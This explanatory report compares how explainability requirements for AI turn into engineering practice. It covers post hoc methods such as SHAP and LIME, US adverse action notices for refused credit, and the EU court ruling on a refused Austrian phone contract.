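# How the Same Explainability Requirement Becomes Different Engineering Practice in the EU, China and the United States

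## What an explainability rule asks for, and how it reaches a product

Explainability rules require companies that build or use an AI system to give some explanation of how it works or why it produced a particular result. These rules exist because lenders, employers and online platforms rely on statistical models with thousands or even billions of internal settings, and the people who run the models often cannot tell from those settings why one applicant got a loan and another did not. The European Union, China and the United States all have such rules. They also have looser transparency rules, which cover any information about an AI system, including the fact that a company uses one.

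The wording that most governments share comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly rich countries that includes the United States. Principle 1.3 of its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, revised May 2024) calls on everyone who plays an active part in building, deploying or running AI to provide "meaningful information, appropriate to the context". People should get a general understanding of AI systems and their limits, and should know when they are dealing with one. People affected by an output should get plain information on the data, factors, processes or logic behind it, "where feasible and useful". Anyone harmed by an output should get enough information to challenge it.

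Those words about feasibility apply only to the duty to explain outputs, and the Recommendation does not specify who judges what is feasible. It is also not binding, and the OECD classes it as a political commitment. China was not on the OECD list of adherents as of December 2023, although in June 2019 G20 leaders, including China's, had welcomed principles drawn from the Recommendation. By May 2023, governments had reported over 1,000 policy initiatives in line with the principles, according to the OECD's *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence*. The EU and the United States have adopted the OECD definition of an AI system, but they have not converged in the same way on explanation.

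*AI Transparency and Explainability* (Giardini and Fischer, 2024) found that national rules implemented Principle 1.3 in widely different ways. Giardini and Fischer worked at Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation that had coded 11 AI rulebooks from seven jurisdictions with a single taxonomy. *Two AI Transparency Concerns that Governments Should Align On* (Giardini, Fischer and Fritz, 2024) reported that all 11 required some technical disclosure about how AI systems function, but the requirements differed in scope, detail and format. Brazil's bill covered every AI system, required little detail and prescribed no format. The EU's AI Act covered only high-risk systems and general-purpose models, listed the types of technical information due and required disclosure in a public registry. Texts from Argentina, Brazil, the EU, South Korea and the United States gave individuals a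 right to specific information about how a system works, but none of the three Chinese regulations did.

Some of that contrast comes from the choice of texts. The American ones were the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, President Biden's executive order on AI and a voluntary risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). None directly bound private firms. The 11 texts did not include lending and data protection statutes, which contain several of the oldest explanation duties.

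The rules have also changed since July 2024, with no sign of a move towards a common format. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. South Korea now has an AI Basic Act, and a bill to amend it would add tiered disclosure duties for generative AI, according to *AI View* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Simmons & Simmons. The bulletin also lists new transparency guidelines from the European Commission and a package of amendments to the AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, with enforcement a year later, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*.

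### From clause to product

An engineer can't tell what to build from a phrase like "meaningful information" alone, so other people have to make it specific. A regulator publishes guidance on what the clause means, a standards committee turns the guidance into terms and test methods, the company picks a technique and designs something around it, and an auditor or examiner reviews the result. The company ends up with a compliance artefact, something concrete it builds to satisfy the rule, such as a notice, a log, a test report, a filing or a button in an app.

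The company itself often decides first whether a rule covers its system. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) cites an appliedAI Institute study of more than 100 AI systems, which classed 18 per cent as high-risk and 42 per cent as low-risk. The classification of the other 40 per cent was unclear, and someone in a legal department has to decide such cases before they reach an engineer.

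The best-documented route is through finance, because bank supervisors expected firms to account for their models well before there were AI laws. *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), reviews the guidelines of the few national authorities that have them. Most of these guidelines imply explainability without mentioning it, through their expectations that directors understand the firm's models, developers document theory and assumptions, and independent validators judge whether a model is conceptually sound.

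Insurance supervisors have been more specific. Their international association advises supervisors to require that insurers "meaningfully explain" the outcomes of their AI systems. It suggests that an insurer could deploy a complex system only together with software that attributes each output to its inputs, or use a simpler model where the risks are high or the software is weak. The association thus suggests a type of software, but the insurer's data scientists still choose the tool and its settings, and somebody else at the insurer probably writes the explanation that the policyholder reads.

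Guidelines with the same purpose can differ in what they require when a bank buys a model from a vendor who will not disclose how it works. Under the American guidance of 2011, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note, the bank could rely more on sensitivity analysis (varying the inputs and watching the output) and on benchmarking. Japan's Financial Services Agency concedes that validation may have to rest on the best available information. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates treats a vendor model that the bank does not fully understand as unfit for purpose. The same gap in knowledge can therefore lead to more testing in one country and rule out the product in another. This gap is common. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half the respondents only partly understood the AI they used, because third parties had supplied the models.

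The EU, China and the United States also differ in who checks compliance. In Al-Maamari's comparison, the EU relies on conformity assessment, a check by the provider or an outside body before a product goes on sale. China often requires registration with the authorities and audits of algorithms. In the United States, each agency oversees its own sector. Technical standards therefore matter more in some of these systems than in others. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a European harmonised standard, anyone who follows it gets a presumption of conformity with the law, so the committee that drafts the standard can decide what is enough to comply.

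American banks, by contrast, are responsible for choosing their own practices under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three agencies issued jointly in April 2026. A bank faces no supervisory criticism merely for ignoring the guidance, but examiners can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices.

### Five questions

Most of these differences concern who must receive the explanation (the addressee), what it must explain (one decision, a model or an organisation), when it is due, what form it takes and who checks it. The table compares two of the texts above on these five points.

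| | OECD, Principle 1.3 | Federal Reserve, 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | People whom an output affects; stakeholders in general | The bank's own managers, model users and validators |
| Subject | A single output; AI systems in general | The model: its design, data, assumptions and limits |
| Timing | None given | Generally before first use, then during monitoring |
| Form | Plain, easy-to-understand information | Documentation and test results, as the bank sees fit |
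| Checker | None named | Experts with enough independence to challenge the model |

A bank could do everything in the right-hand column and still have no explanation to send to a customer it has refused. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found this gap in the guidelines they reviewed, which address what happens inside the firm but do not explicitly cover its responsibility to the people its decisions affect.

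Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute, whose work Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, weigh four things in deciding how much explanation is enough: what needs explaining, to whom, how much is at stake in the model's use, and how complex the model is. Where supervisors scale their demands to risk, explainability matters most for the models that lack it, because an opaque model in an important role gets a high risk rating and therefore closer scrutiny.

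### Competing definitions

Explainability has no settled meaning. In March 2021, five American financial regulators defined it in the FDIC's *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence* as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs". They distinguished global explainability, which concerns a system's overall functioning, from local explainability, which concerns how it arrives at one outcome. They did not specify who should understand the system. That August, one of the five, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), specified bank personnel in a handbook that defined explainability as the extent to which they reasonably understand the system's processes and outcomes.

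The OECD has a different reader in mind, the person affected by the output. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority describes explainability as how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. A long technical file may satisfy a bank's own staff but be useless to a customer, while a clear two-line letter gives a validator almost nothing to check.

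The American definitions have less authority than they did. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin of 17 April, rescinded the handbook booklet, and the joint guidance issued the same day defines neither explainability nor interpretability. It mentions "interpretability measures" once, as something that may be more practical for some models than evaluating their theory. The guidance does not cover generative AI or agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own). The agencies plan a request for information on banks' use of AI, which may reopen the question.

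The term "interpretability" causes even more confusion. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how, meaning the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings. In their usage, an interpretable model is always explainable, but not vice versa. They acknowledge that NIST reverses the terms, using "explainability" for how a decision was made and "interpretability" for why it was made and what it means to the user. A vendor who promises an "interpretable" system could therefore keep that promise by describing how the system works under the first definition, or by giving reasons for its outputs under the second.

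The international standards bodies ISO and IEC approach explainability through methods. They published their technical specification, TS 6254, in September 2025. *Global guidance set to drive trust and transparency in AI decision-making* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, describes explainable AI as the methods and techniques that help make outputs and decisions understandable to humans. It lists clinicians, financial advisers, policymakers, patients and individual users among those humans, a range broad enough to include both the OECD's reader and the OCC's.

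Chinese standards use the term 可解释性 (*kějiěshìxìng*), which translators use for both "explainability" and "interpretability". A rough Chinese translation of the Bank for International Settlements paper, *管理解释*, uses it for both the term that policymakers prefer and the term that academics prefer, so the contrast in the English is lost. The term alone doesn't show whether a Chinese standard requires reasons for an output or insight into how the system works, so the test items under that heading have to specify which.

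### The basic methods

Some models, such as small decision trees, need no special method to explain them. A small decision tree is a chain of if-then rules, and a reader can trace an applicant's path through it. For models too complicated to read this way, engineers mostly use post hoc techniques, which analyse a model's behaviour after it has produced its output.

Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the output. An insurer might tell a customer that driving history had a 40 per cent impact on the premium, vehicle type 30 per cent and location 20 per cent, an example that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues take from the insurance supervisors. (The shares add up to 90. The customer does not learn about the rest.)

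Shapley values are one way to compute such shares, and SHAP, the software method built on them, is among the most widely used at British financial firms. Suppose a lender's model gives a typical approved customer 700 points and a refused applicant 560. The applicant differs from the typical customer in having a lower income and a missed payment. The lower income alone would reduce the score to 660, and the missed payment alone would reduce it to 640. Together they reduce it by 140 points, more than the sum of their separate effects. If income is counted first, it accounts for 40 points of the drop and the missed payment for the other 100. If the missed payment is counted first, it accounts for 60 points and income for 80. Each factor's Shapley value is its average over the two orders, which is 60 points for income and 80 for the missed payment, adding up to the full 140.

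For *n* inputs the share of input *i* is

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

where the sum runs over all n! orders, P is the set of inputs that come before *i* in a given order, and v is the model's output when the inputs in the brackets take the applicant's values and the others keep those of the comparison group. Twenty inputs have about 2.4 quintillion orders, so software takes shortcuts.

Two correct calculations can give different main reasons for the same refusal, depending on which comparison group is chosen. If the same applicant is compared with customers who have also missed a payment but earn a typical income, the starting point is 640 and income accounts for the whole 80-point gap. The missed payment, which was the main reason in the previous calculation, now contributes nothing.

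A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have had to differ for the decision to change. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give the example of telling an applicant with an income of £30,000 that £45,000 would have secured the loan. They think this form may suit laypeople better than a technical account. If the pass mark in the earlier scoring example is 620, the applicant would have passed with either a typical income (640 points) or a clean payment record (660). Both explanations are true, so someone at the lender has to choose which one to put in the letter.

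Partial dependence plots describe the model as a whole. The lender sets every past applicant's income to £20,000, runs the model and averages the scores. It repeats this at £30,000, £40,000 and so on, then joins the averages into a curve. But if extra income raised the score for half the applicants and lowered it equally for the other half, the curve would be flat and income would seem not to matter. A variant with one line per applicant shows the opposing effects.

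A surrogate model is a simple model that engineers fit to imitate a complicated one. LIME, the best-known technique of this kind, imitates the complicated model around a single case. The software makes many small changes to the applicant's income and debts, records what the model returns each time, and fits a simple formula to the results. For people similar to this applicant, the formula might add four points for each extra £1,000 of income, but it could be badly wrong for someone who earns three times as much.

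All these methods raise the problem of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed. Attributions from LIME or SHAP may not match it, small changes to the input can produce very different explanations, and there is no generally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct. Bordt and colleagues, in a 2022 paper cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, argue that post hoc explanations fail where the parties have opposing interests, because the explanations are ambiguous, open to manipulation and cannot supply a single true reason. A lender and an applicant who wants to contest a refusal are in roughly that position. The objection applies less when a bank's own validators use the same tools to look for faults, because they have less reason to choose a flattering explanation.

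A language model that names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas may have worked out "Texas" first, or it may have merely learned that Dallas and Austin go together. The answer is the same either way, so researchers who study model internals look for the difference in the calculations between question and answer. In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues built attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, to trace part of the chain of intermediate steps from prompt to response. Asking the model to write out its reasoning takes much less work, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that a plausible written account need not reflect how the model reached its answer.

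## A refused loan in the United States: the list of reasons

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since 1976, when Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which forbids lending discrimination on grounds such as race, sex and age. A Senate committee argued that lenders would discriminate less if they knew they had to explain their decisions, and that refused applicants would learn where their credit was weak, according to *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, an article in the Federal Reserve journal *Consumer Compliance Outlook*.

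A lender must send an adverse action notice when it refuses credit or worsens the terms of an existing account. It has 30 days from receiving a complete application to send the notice. It can either include its reasons or tell applicants that they have a right to ask for them.

The Act requires only "specific reasons". The details are in section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) maintains, and in the official commentary on that section. Under the regulation, a lender can't simply tell applicants that they failed its internal standards or missed the qualifying score. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must relate only to factors "actually scored in the system" the lender uses, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the letter must name it,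 even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

The commentary is much less demanding about what the reasons convey. A lender "need not describe how or why" a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Regulation B doesn't set a number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help. A lender can therefore comply with four short phrases, without saying how much each factor counted or what would have changed the outcome.

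Many lenders combine a score with fixed rules and a loan officer's judgement, so their systems have to record which of these decided the case. If the applicant failed on the score, the reasons must come from the score. If the applicant passed but a loan officer then refused the loan, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If a borderline score sent the application to an officer, the reasons must come from both. If a rule refuses anyone with a bankruptcy, the bankruptcy is the only reason given. Lenders generally have to keep the application records for 25 months after they notify a consumer of the decision.

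When a credit score contributes to a refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to give the applicant the score and a second list, with up to four key factors that lowered the score (five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them). These factors explain the credit score, which may be only one input to the lender's decision, and disclosing them does not satisfy ECOA.

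### Choosing reasons from a score

The commentary's advice on choosing reasons fits a scorecard, the traditional kind of credit model. A scorecard awards points for each factor, such as income or length of credit history, and adds them up. Hardly anyone gets full points on every factor, so the lender needs a comparison group to decide which low scores to give as reasons.

One accepted method compares the refused applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. The factors on which the refused applicant fell furthest below that average become the reasons. The other method uses the average for all applicants.

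Comparing a refused applicant with people who narrowly qualified shows what separates the applicant from them, while comparing the applicant with all applicants shows where the applicant is weaker than usual. A lender may use either comparison, even when the two would produce different reasons, or any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either.

### Reasons from a machine-learning model

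Many machine-learning models have no separate points for each factor. The effect of a missed payment may depend on income, the age of the account and hundreds of other inputs, so the lender has no factor scores to subtract. Shapley values can fill this gap, because they divide the difference between two applicants' scores among the inputs. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) sets out a version in which the lender compares the refused applicant with several people who passed:

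Cⱼ = Σ ωᵣ φⱼ(x, r)

Here x is the refused applicant, r runs over the reference applicants, and φⱼ(x, r) is the Shapley value of factor j when the lender replaces r's values with x's. The weights ωᵣ add up to one. The factor with the largest C is the leading candidate to list in the letter.

On an ordinary scorecard, Shapley values reduce to the commentary's own arithmetic. Because the points add up, the Shapley value of income is the reference applicant's income points minus the refused applicant's. Its average equals the shortfall in the near-pass method if the reference applicants are everyone who narrowly passed, or the shortfall in the all-applicant method if they are all applicants. This gives lenders a good argument that Shapley values fall within the rule, at least if they use one of the commentary's comparison groups. The argument is weaker for models whose inputs interact, because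 the CFPB has not defined "substantially similar" for them.

The lender also has to choose a scale. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) recommends comparing log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of default (the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment), because lenders typically fit their models on that scale. Doubling the odds raises a safe applicant's chance of default from 1 to about 2 per cent and a risky applicant's from 40 to about 57 per cent. The two increases are equal in log-odds, but the second is far larger in percentage points, so the choice of scale can change the order of the reasons.

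The way a lender groups the inputs also affects how much weight each reason gets. Suppose a score falls by 60 points only when an applicant has high card balances, a low credit limit and a missed payment all at once. If the lender treats these as three inputs, each gets 20 points, so the two card inputs together get 40. If the lender first combines the card inputs into one block, the block and the missed payment each get 30. The missed payment now counts as much as the card inputs combined, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. The total is correct either way, so the arithmetic doesn't determine which grouping to use. It also doesn't show whether the lender picked a suitable comparison group. FinRegLab's *AI FAQS*, a guide from an American non-profit that studies financial technology, says that choice can matter as much as the choice of method.

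After finding the main inputs, the lender translates them into reason codes, the standard phrases that appear in the letter. Regulation B's sample forms list common ones, such as "length of employment" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". Lenders like these phrases because they are understandable to applicants, carry less regulatory risk and reveal little about a proprietary model.

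Translating a model's inputs into listed reasons can hide why a loan was refused. A model might treat mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late as three inputs. If the lender ranks them separately, none may reach the top four, even though late mortgage payments together counted most against the applicant. If the lender groups inputs too broadly, the stated reason may not be specific enough. For instance, attributing much of the refusal to "revolving credit" does not show whether the applicant's balance was too high or the limit too low.

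### FinRegLab's tests

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, by FinRegLab and the Stanford researchers Blattner and Spiess (2023), is the most detailed public test of these tools. The team used credit-bureau records of about 650,000 people who applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012. They built two simple models with 44 inputs, one of them a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. They also built two complex models with 652 inputs: a neural network and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees.

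The researchers then drew 3,000 applicants for whom XGBoost predicted a chance of default above 10 per cent, and treated them as refused. Five companies used their own software to name four reasons for each refusal, and the researchers added four versions of the open-source tools SHAP and LIME. No one knew the true reasons, so the team had to test indirectly for what it called fidelity, which is close to faithfulness.

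In the lookalike test, the researchers searched for another applicant who closely matched the refused one on the four named inputs. If those inputs explained the refusal, the model should usually refuse the lookalike too. The researchers also counted how many of the four reasons any two tools shared for the same applicant and model.

| How the tool chose four inputs | Lookalikes accepted: complex models | Lookalikes accepted: logistic regression | Shared reasons: complex models | Shared reasons: logistic regression |
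|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, inputs that most raised the predicted risk | 4% | 9% | 1.8 of 4 | 2.4 of 4 |
| LIME | 28% | 18% | 0.3 of 4 | 1.1 of 4 |
| At random | 33% | 27% | not tested | not tested |

On the complex models, LIME did little better than a random choice. SHAP did well only when the tool ranked inputs by how much they raised the predicted risk. Two of the nine entries ranked SHAP values by size alone, so an input that had helped the applicant could appear as a reason for refusal. In the worse of these two, the model accepted 24 per cent of the lookalikes. A lender could therefore get poor reasons from well-regarded software because of one setting.

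A tool could score well on a lookalike test by naming an input that is only correlated with the real cause. So the researchers also changed each named input in the applicant's favour and measured how far the predicted risk fell. On the complex models, changing the inputs named by the better SHAP tools lowered the risk by 4 percentage points on average, more than changing random inputs or the most closely correlated ones. Changing the inputs named by LIME raised it slightly on average.

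Even the good tools often disagreed. On a complex model, two of them shared fewer than half their reasons. Blattner and Spiess attribute much of the disagreement to closely related inputs, but sorting the inputs into 14 groups, such as credit utilisation or severe delinquency, raised the overlap only to about 2.3 of four reasons. It passed three only with categories as broad as "mortgage" and "credit card". Two lenders with the same model could therefore send the same applicant noticeably different letters, and both might comply, because Regulation B does not prescribe a single method.

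The four reasons also left most of the refusal unexplained. When the researchers improved all four inputs identified by the best tool at once, only 15 per cent of applicants fell below the 10 per cent threshold on the complex models, though some applicants were far above it. The commentary's advice to stop at about four reasons suits a scorecard with a dozen factors much better than a model that bases a decision on hundreds.

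Applicants might reasonably read the letter as advice. At a CFPB event in October 2020, some teams proposed notices that would tell people how to improve their chances. Blattner and Spiess tested whether companies' tools could provide this kind of counterfactual explanation. They asked for a feasible path to approval within a year, preferably with no more than four changes. For the logistic regression model, the suggested paths worked for 80 per cent of applicants on average and needed about eight changes each. For the XGBoost model, they worked for 36 per cent and needed 62 changes. One tool reached 98 per cent on XGBoost by suggesting an average of 235 changes per person. For about a third of applicants, the suggested path had nothing in common with the reasons the same company had given for the refusal.

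The tests did not cover the letter itself, because the data provider had masked the names of some inputs and the companies could not translate their results into reason codes. The study therefore doesn't measure how much accuracy would be lost in that translation. The models were also less developed than a lender's own would be. The comparison between tools is more reliable than any single percentage.

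### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB at first emphasised how much room Regulation B leaves for AI. In a blog post, it pointed out that lenders need not explain how a factor relates to creditworthiness or use any particular list of reasons. It took a stricter position in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), where it warned that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. In a footnote, it added that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to validate them. Blattner and Spiess noted that the CFPB did not specify how.

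In September 2023, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* warned lenders against simply choosing the closest reason on the sample form. If a model marked an applicant down because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of shop or goods.

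The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. Acting director Russell Vought argued in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that guidance should reduce the burden on firms, that the agency was scaling back enforcement anyway, and that nobody had good reason to rely on non-binding documents. He left open whether the agency would reissue some of them.

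The withdrawal had a limited effect on the legal duty. The 2023 circular stated that it imposed no legal requirements, and much of the text in both circulars came from rules that still apply. ECOA and Regulation B remain binding, and the official commentary still requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The regulation's notes on its sample forms still bar lenders from ticking the closest phrase when it is not the real reason. The withdrawal did remove the worked examples and the explicit instruction to validate post hoc explanations, which was probably the closest that federal consumer guidance came to a test of faithfulness.

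*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) derives such a test from the purpose of the 1976 amendments, so the case for it does not depend on the circulars. The paper's argument is that if explanations need not be faithful, a lender could cite a harmless reason when the real one was a protected characteristic.

Enforcement now depends more on state attorneys general, other federal agencies and applicants, who can sue. Some states also have their own laws on automated decisions. The consumer-law organisation NCLC (2025) advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

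The CFPB has since narrowed the anti-discrimination rules that the notice was meant to support. Amendments to Regulation B that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral practice can be unlawful if it harms a protected group much more than others. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), it is unclear whether courts will accept the change. Lenders must still give reasons, but a letter to one applicant can't reveal a pattern across groups. The letter may accurately give "length of residence" as the reason even if that factor mostly excludes recent immigrants.

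### What bank examiners look at

Banks also account for their models to federal examiners. For 15 years the main guidance was a Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), letter SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026. The new guidance is non-binding and leaves out generative AI. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas Regulation B has no size threshold for consumer lenders. On the same day, the OCC rescinded its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring, which had an appendix on compliance issues.

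The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so it focuses mainly on what a bad model could cost the bank. A bank could use SHAP both to validate a model and to write its refusal letters, but the validator mostly checks whether the model behaves sensibly across all applicants, such as whether more missed payments generally raise the predicted risk. A model can pass that check even if the software that writes the letters ranks the reasons wrongly.

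The guidance does not cover every decision that requires a notice. Its definition of a "model" excludes fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them, such as a rule that refuses everyone with a recent bankruptcy, but the lender must still tell the applicant that the bankruptcy was a reason for the refusal. The guidance is also addressed only to banking organisations, so an online lender that is not a bank has no duty to follow it, though it must send the same notice as a bank.

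## A refused contract in Austria: the explanation owed under EU law

In the European Union, the main right to an explanation comes from data protection law rather than lending law, so it covers refused phone and electricity contracts as well as refused loans. An American lender has to send or offer its reasons, but a European applicant usually has to ask for them.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Under Article 22, a company may make such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets the person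 demand "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences of the processing.

Lawyers long disagreed about whether those words created a right to an explanation. Górski (2026) notes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that the GDPR explicitly mentions an explanation only in recital 71, part of its preamble, and that some scholars found only a limited right to be informed. The Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law for national courts, settled the question in a dispute over a cheap phone contract.

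### The phone contract

An Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified in court papers as CK. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit bureau then called Bisnode. The Court of Justice of the European Union sets out the facts in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the bureau to explain the logic of its assessment. The bureau went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling CK anything more. The Federal Administrative Court ruled against it in October 2019. The bureau had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting", but the court found that she couldn't tell from this how the bureau had arrived at the score.

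That judgment was final, but the bureau gave CK no further information. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the bureau had done enough. CK challenged that decision in Vienna's Administrative Court, which had to decide what information the bureau must hand over.

The court appointed an expert, who wanted the bureau to disclose the personal data it had used (such as date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores the bureau had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the explanation against other cases.

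There was good reason to want such a check, because the score that the bureau disclosed to CK indicated very good credit standing, yet the refusal rested on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. Even a perfect explanation of the disclosed score might not have explained the refusal. In February 2022 the Vienna court (Verwaltungsgericht Wien, 2022) asked the Court of Justice what information the GDPR required, whether CK had to be able to verify it, and how to handle trade secrets.

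### When a score counts as a decision

The Court of Justice paused CK's case until it had ruled in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau. SCHUFA calculates scores, but its clients decide whom to accept. This arrangement could have left applicants without an explanation, because the bureau could say it had made no decision and the lender could say it didn't know how the score worked.

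The Court of Justice closed this gap on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21 (SCHUFA). It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on the score to enter into, carry out or end a contract, according to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The bureau can therefore owe the explanation even though the lender or phone company sent the refusal. The ruling did not settle how much the bureau has to explain.

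### What the explanation must contain

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held in CK's case that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using their personal data to reach that result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible.

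The judges reached this standard partly by comparing translations of the GDPR. The Dutch word for "meaningful" suggests useful information, the Romanian word suggests relevance, and the German and English words can mean either intelligible or valuable. The judges treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to satisfy all of them. They took "procedure" and "principles" from the Czech and Polish words for "logic". They also reasoned that the right is meant to help people contest decisions, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for them.

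The words "actually applied" matter most to whoever builds the system. A bureau can't meet its duty to explain by describing how credit scoring generally works, or by explaining a calculation other than the one its client used. If the Vienna court finds that the bureau sent the operator a different result from the one it gave CK, the bureau has to explain the difference. This requirement comes close to a legal duty of faithfulness, although the Court of Justice did not say how to measure faithfulness.

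The judges held that a company can't comply merely by handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A complicated model doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. Much of what the Vienna expert asked for would therefore help someone check the score but would not, on its own, explain it to CK. At a minimum, she has to be able to understand which of her personal data the bureau used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she has to understand how the bureau used them.

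The judgment also suggests that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have led to a different result, in effect a counterfactual explanation. In a case like CK's, the bureau might write that it used the applicant's age, sex and address, and that she would have passed with an address in another district. This is only a suggestion, so a company can use another method if the explanation meets the general standard.

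To write that sentence truthfully, the bureau has to rerun the model with one input changed. It therefore has to be able to recover the model version and applicant data used for the original score, even if the request comes years later. Austrian courts ruled in 2025 and 2026 on scores that bureaus had supplied between 2016 and 2019.

An American adverse action notice would probably fall short of this standard, because its short phrases don't show how the lender used the information. But American law requires companies to name the principal reasons for a refusal, which the Court of Justice did not explicitly require. A European bureau could describe its procedure and give one true counterfactual without ranking the factors.

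### Who sees a trade secret

Austrian law used to block people's access to personal data, as a rule, if access would reveal a company's trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule, because it requires weighing the interests in each case.

A company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The list of other people's scores that the Vienna expert wanted would go through this process, and the court might show CK all, part or none of it.

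In practice, a bureau that relies on secrecy needs both a short explanation for the applicant and a technical file for the authority. The formula is useless as an explanation, but it belongs in the technical file, where a specialist can use it to check whether the short explanation is true. The applicant will often have to rely on that check.

### Three rights with different triggers

Two newer EU laws also give people a right to an explanation. The revised Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026 and covers lending to consumers. Article 86 of the AI Act covers people affected by decisions based on the output of AI systems that the Act lists as high-risk, which include most systems for judging people's creditworthiness. Article 13 separately requires developers to give instructions to the organisations that use high-risk systems.

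| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A decision based on a listed high-risk system's output, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
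| Addressee | The person whose data the company used | The consumer | The person affected |
| Who must explain | The company responsible for the processing, which may be a credit bureau | The lender | The organisation using the system |
| Content | The logic involved, its significance and its likely consequences | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | The role of the AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

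For loans, the directive's duty to explain is the easiest to trigger. Under the GDPR, a lender can argue that a loan officer made the real decision, so it was not solely automated. Under the directive, the lender owes an explanation if automated processing was "involved", whatever part the officer played. Górski points out that the directive's wording about logic, significance and effects closely follows the GDPR's, which makes the GDPR a useful guide to what lenders must say. Courts will therefore probably apply much of the CK judgment to loans. The directive would not have helped CK, because an ordinary phone subscription is not a loan. Countries also implement the directive through their own laws, so the details can vary.

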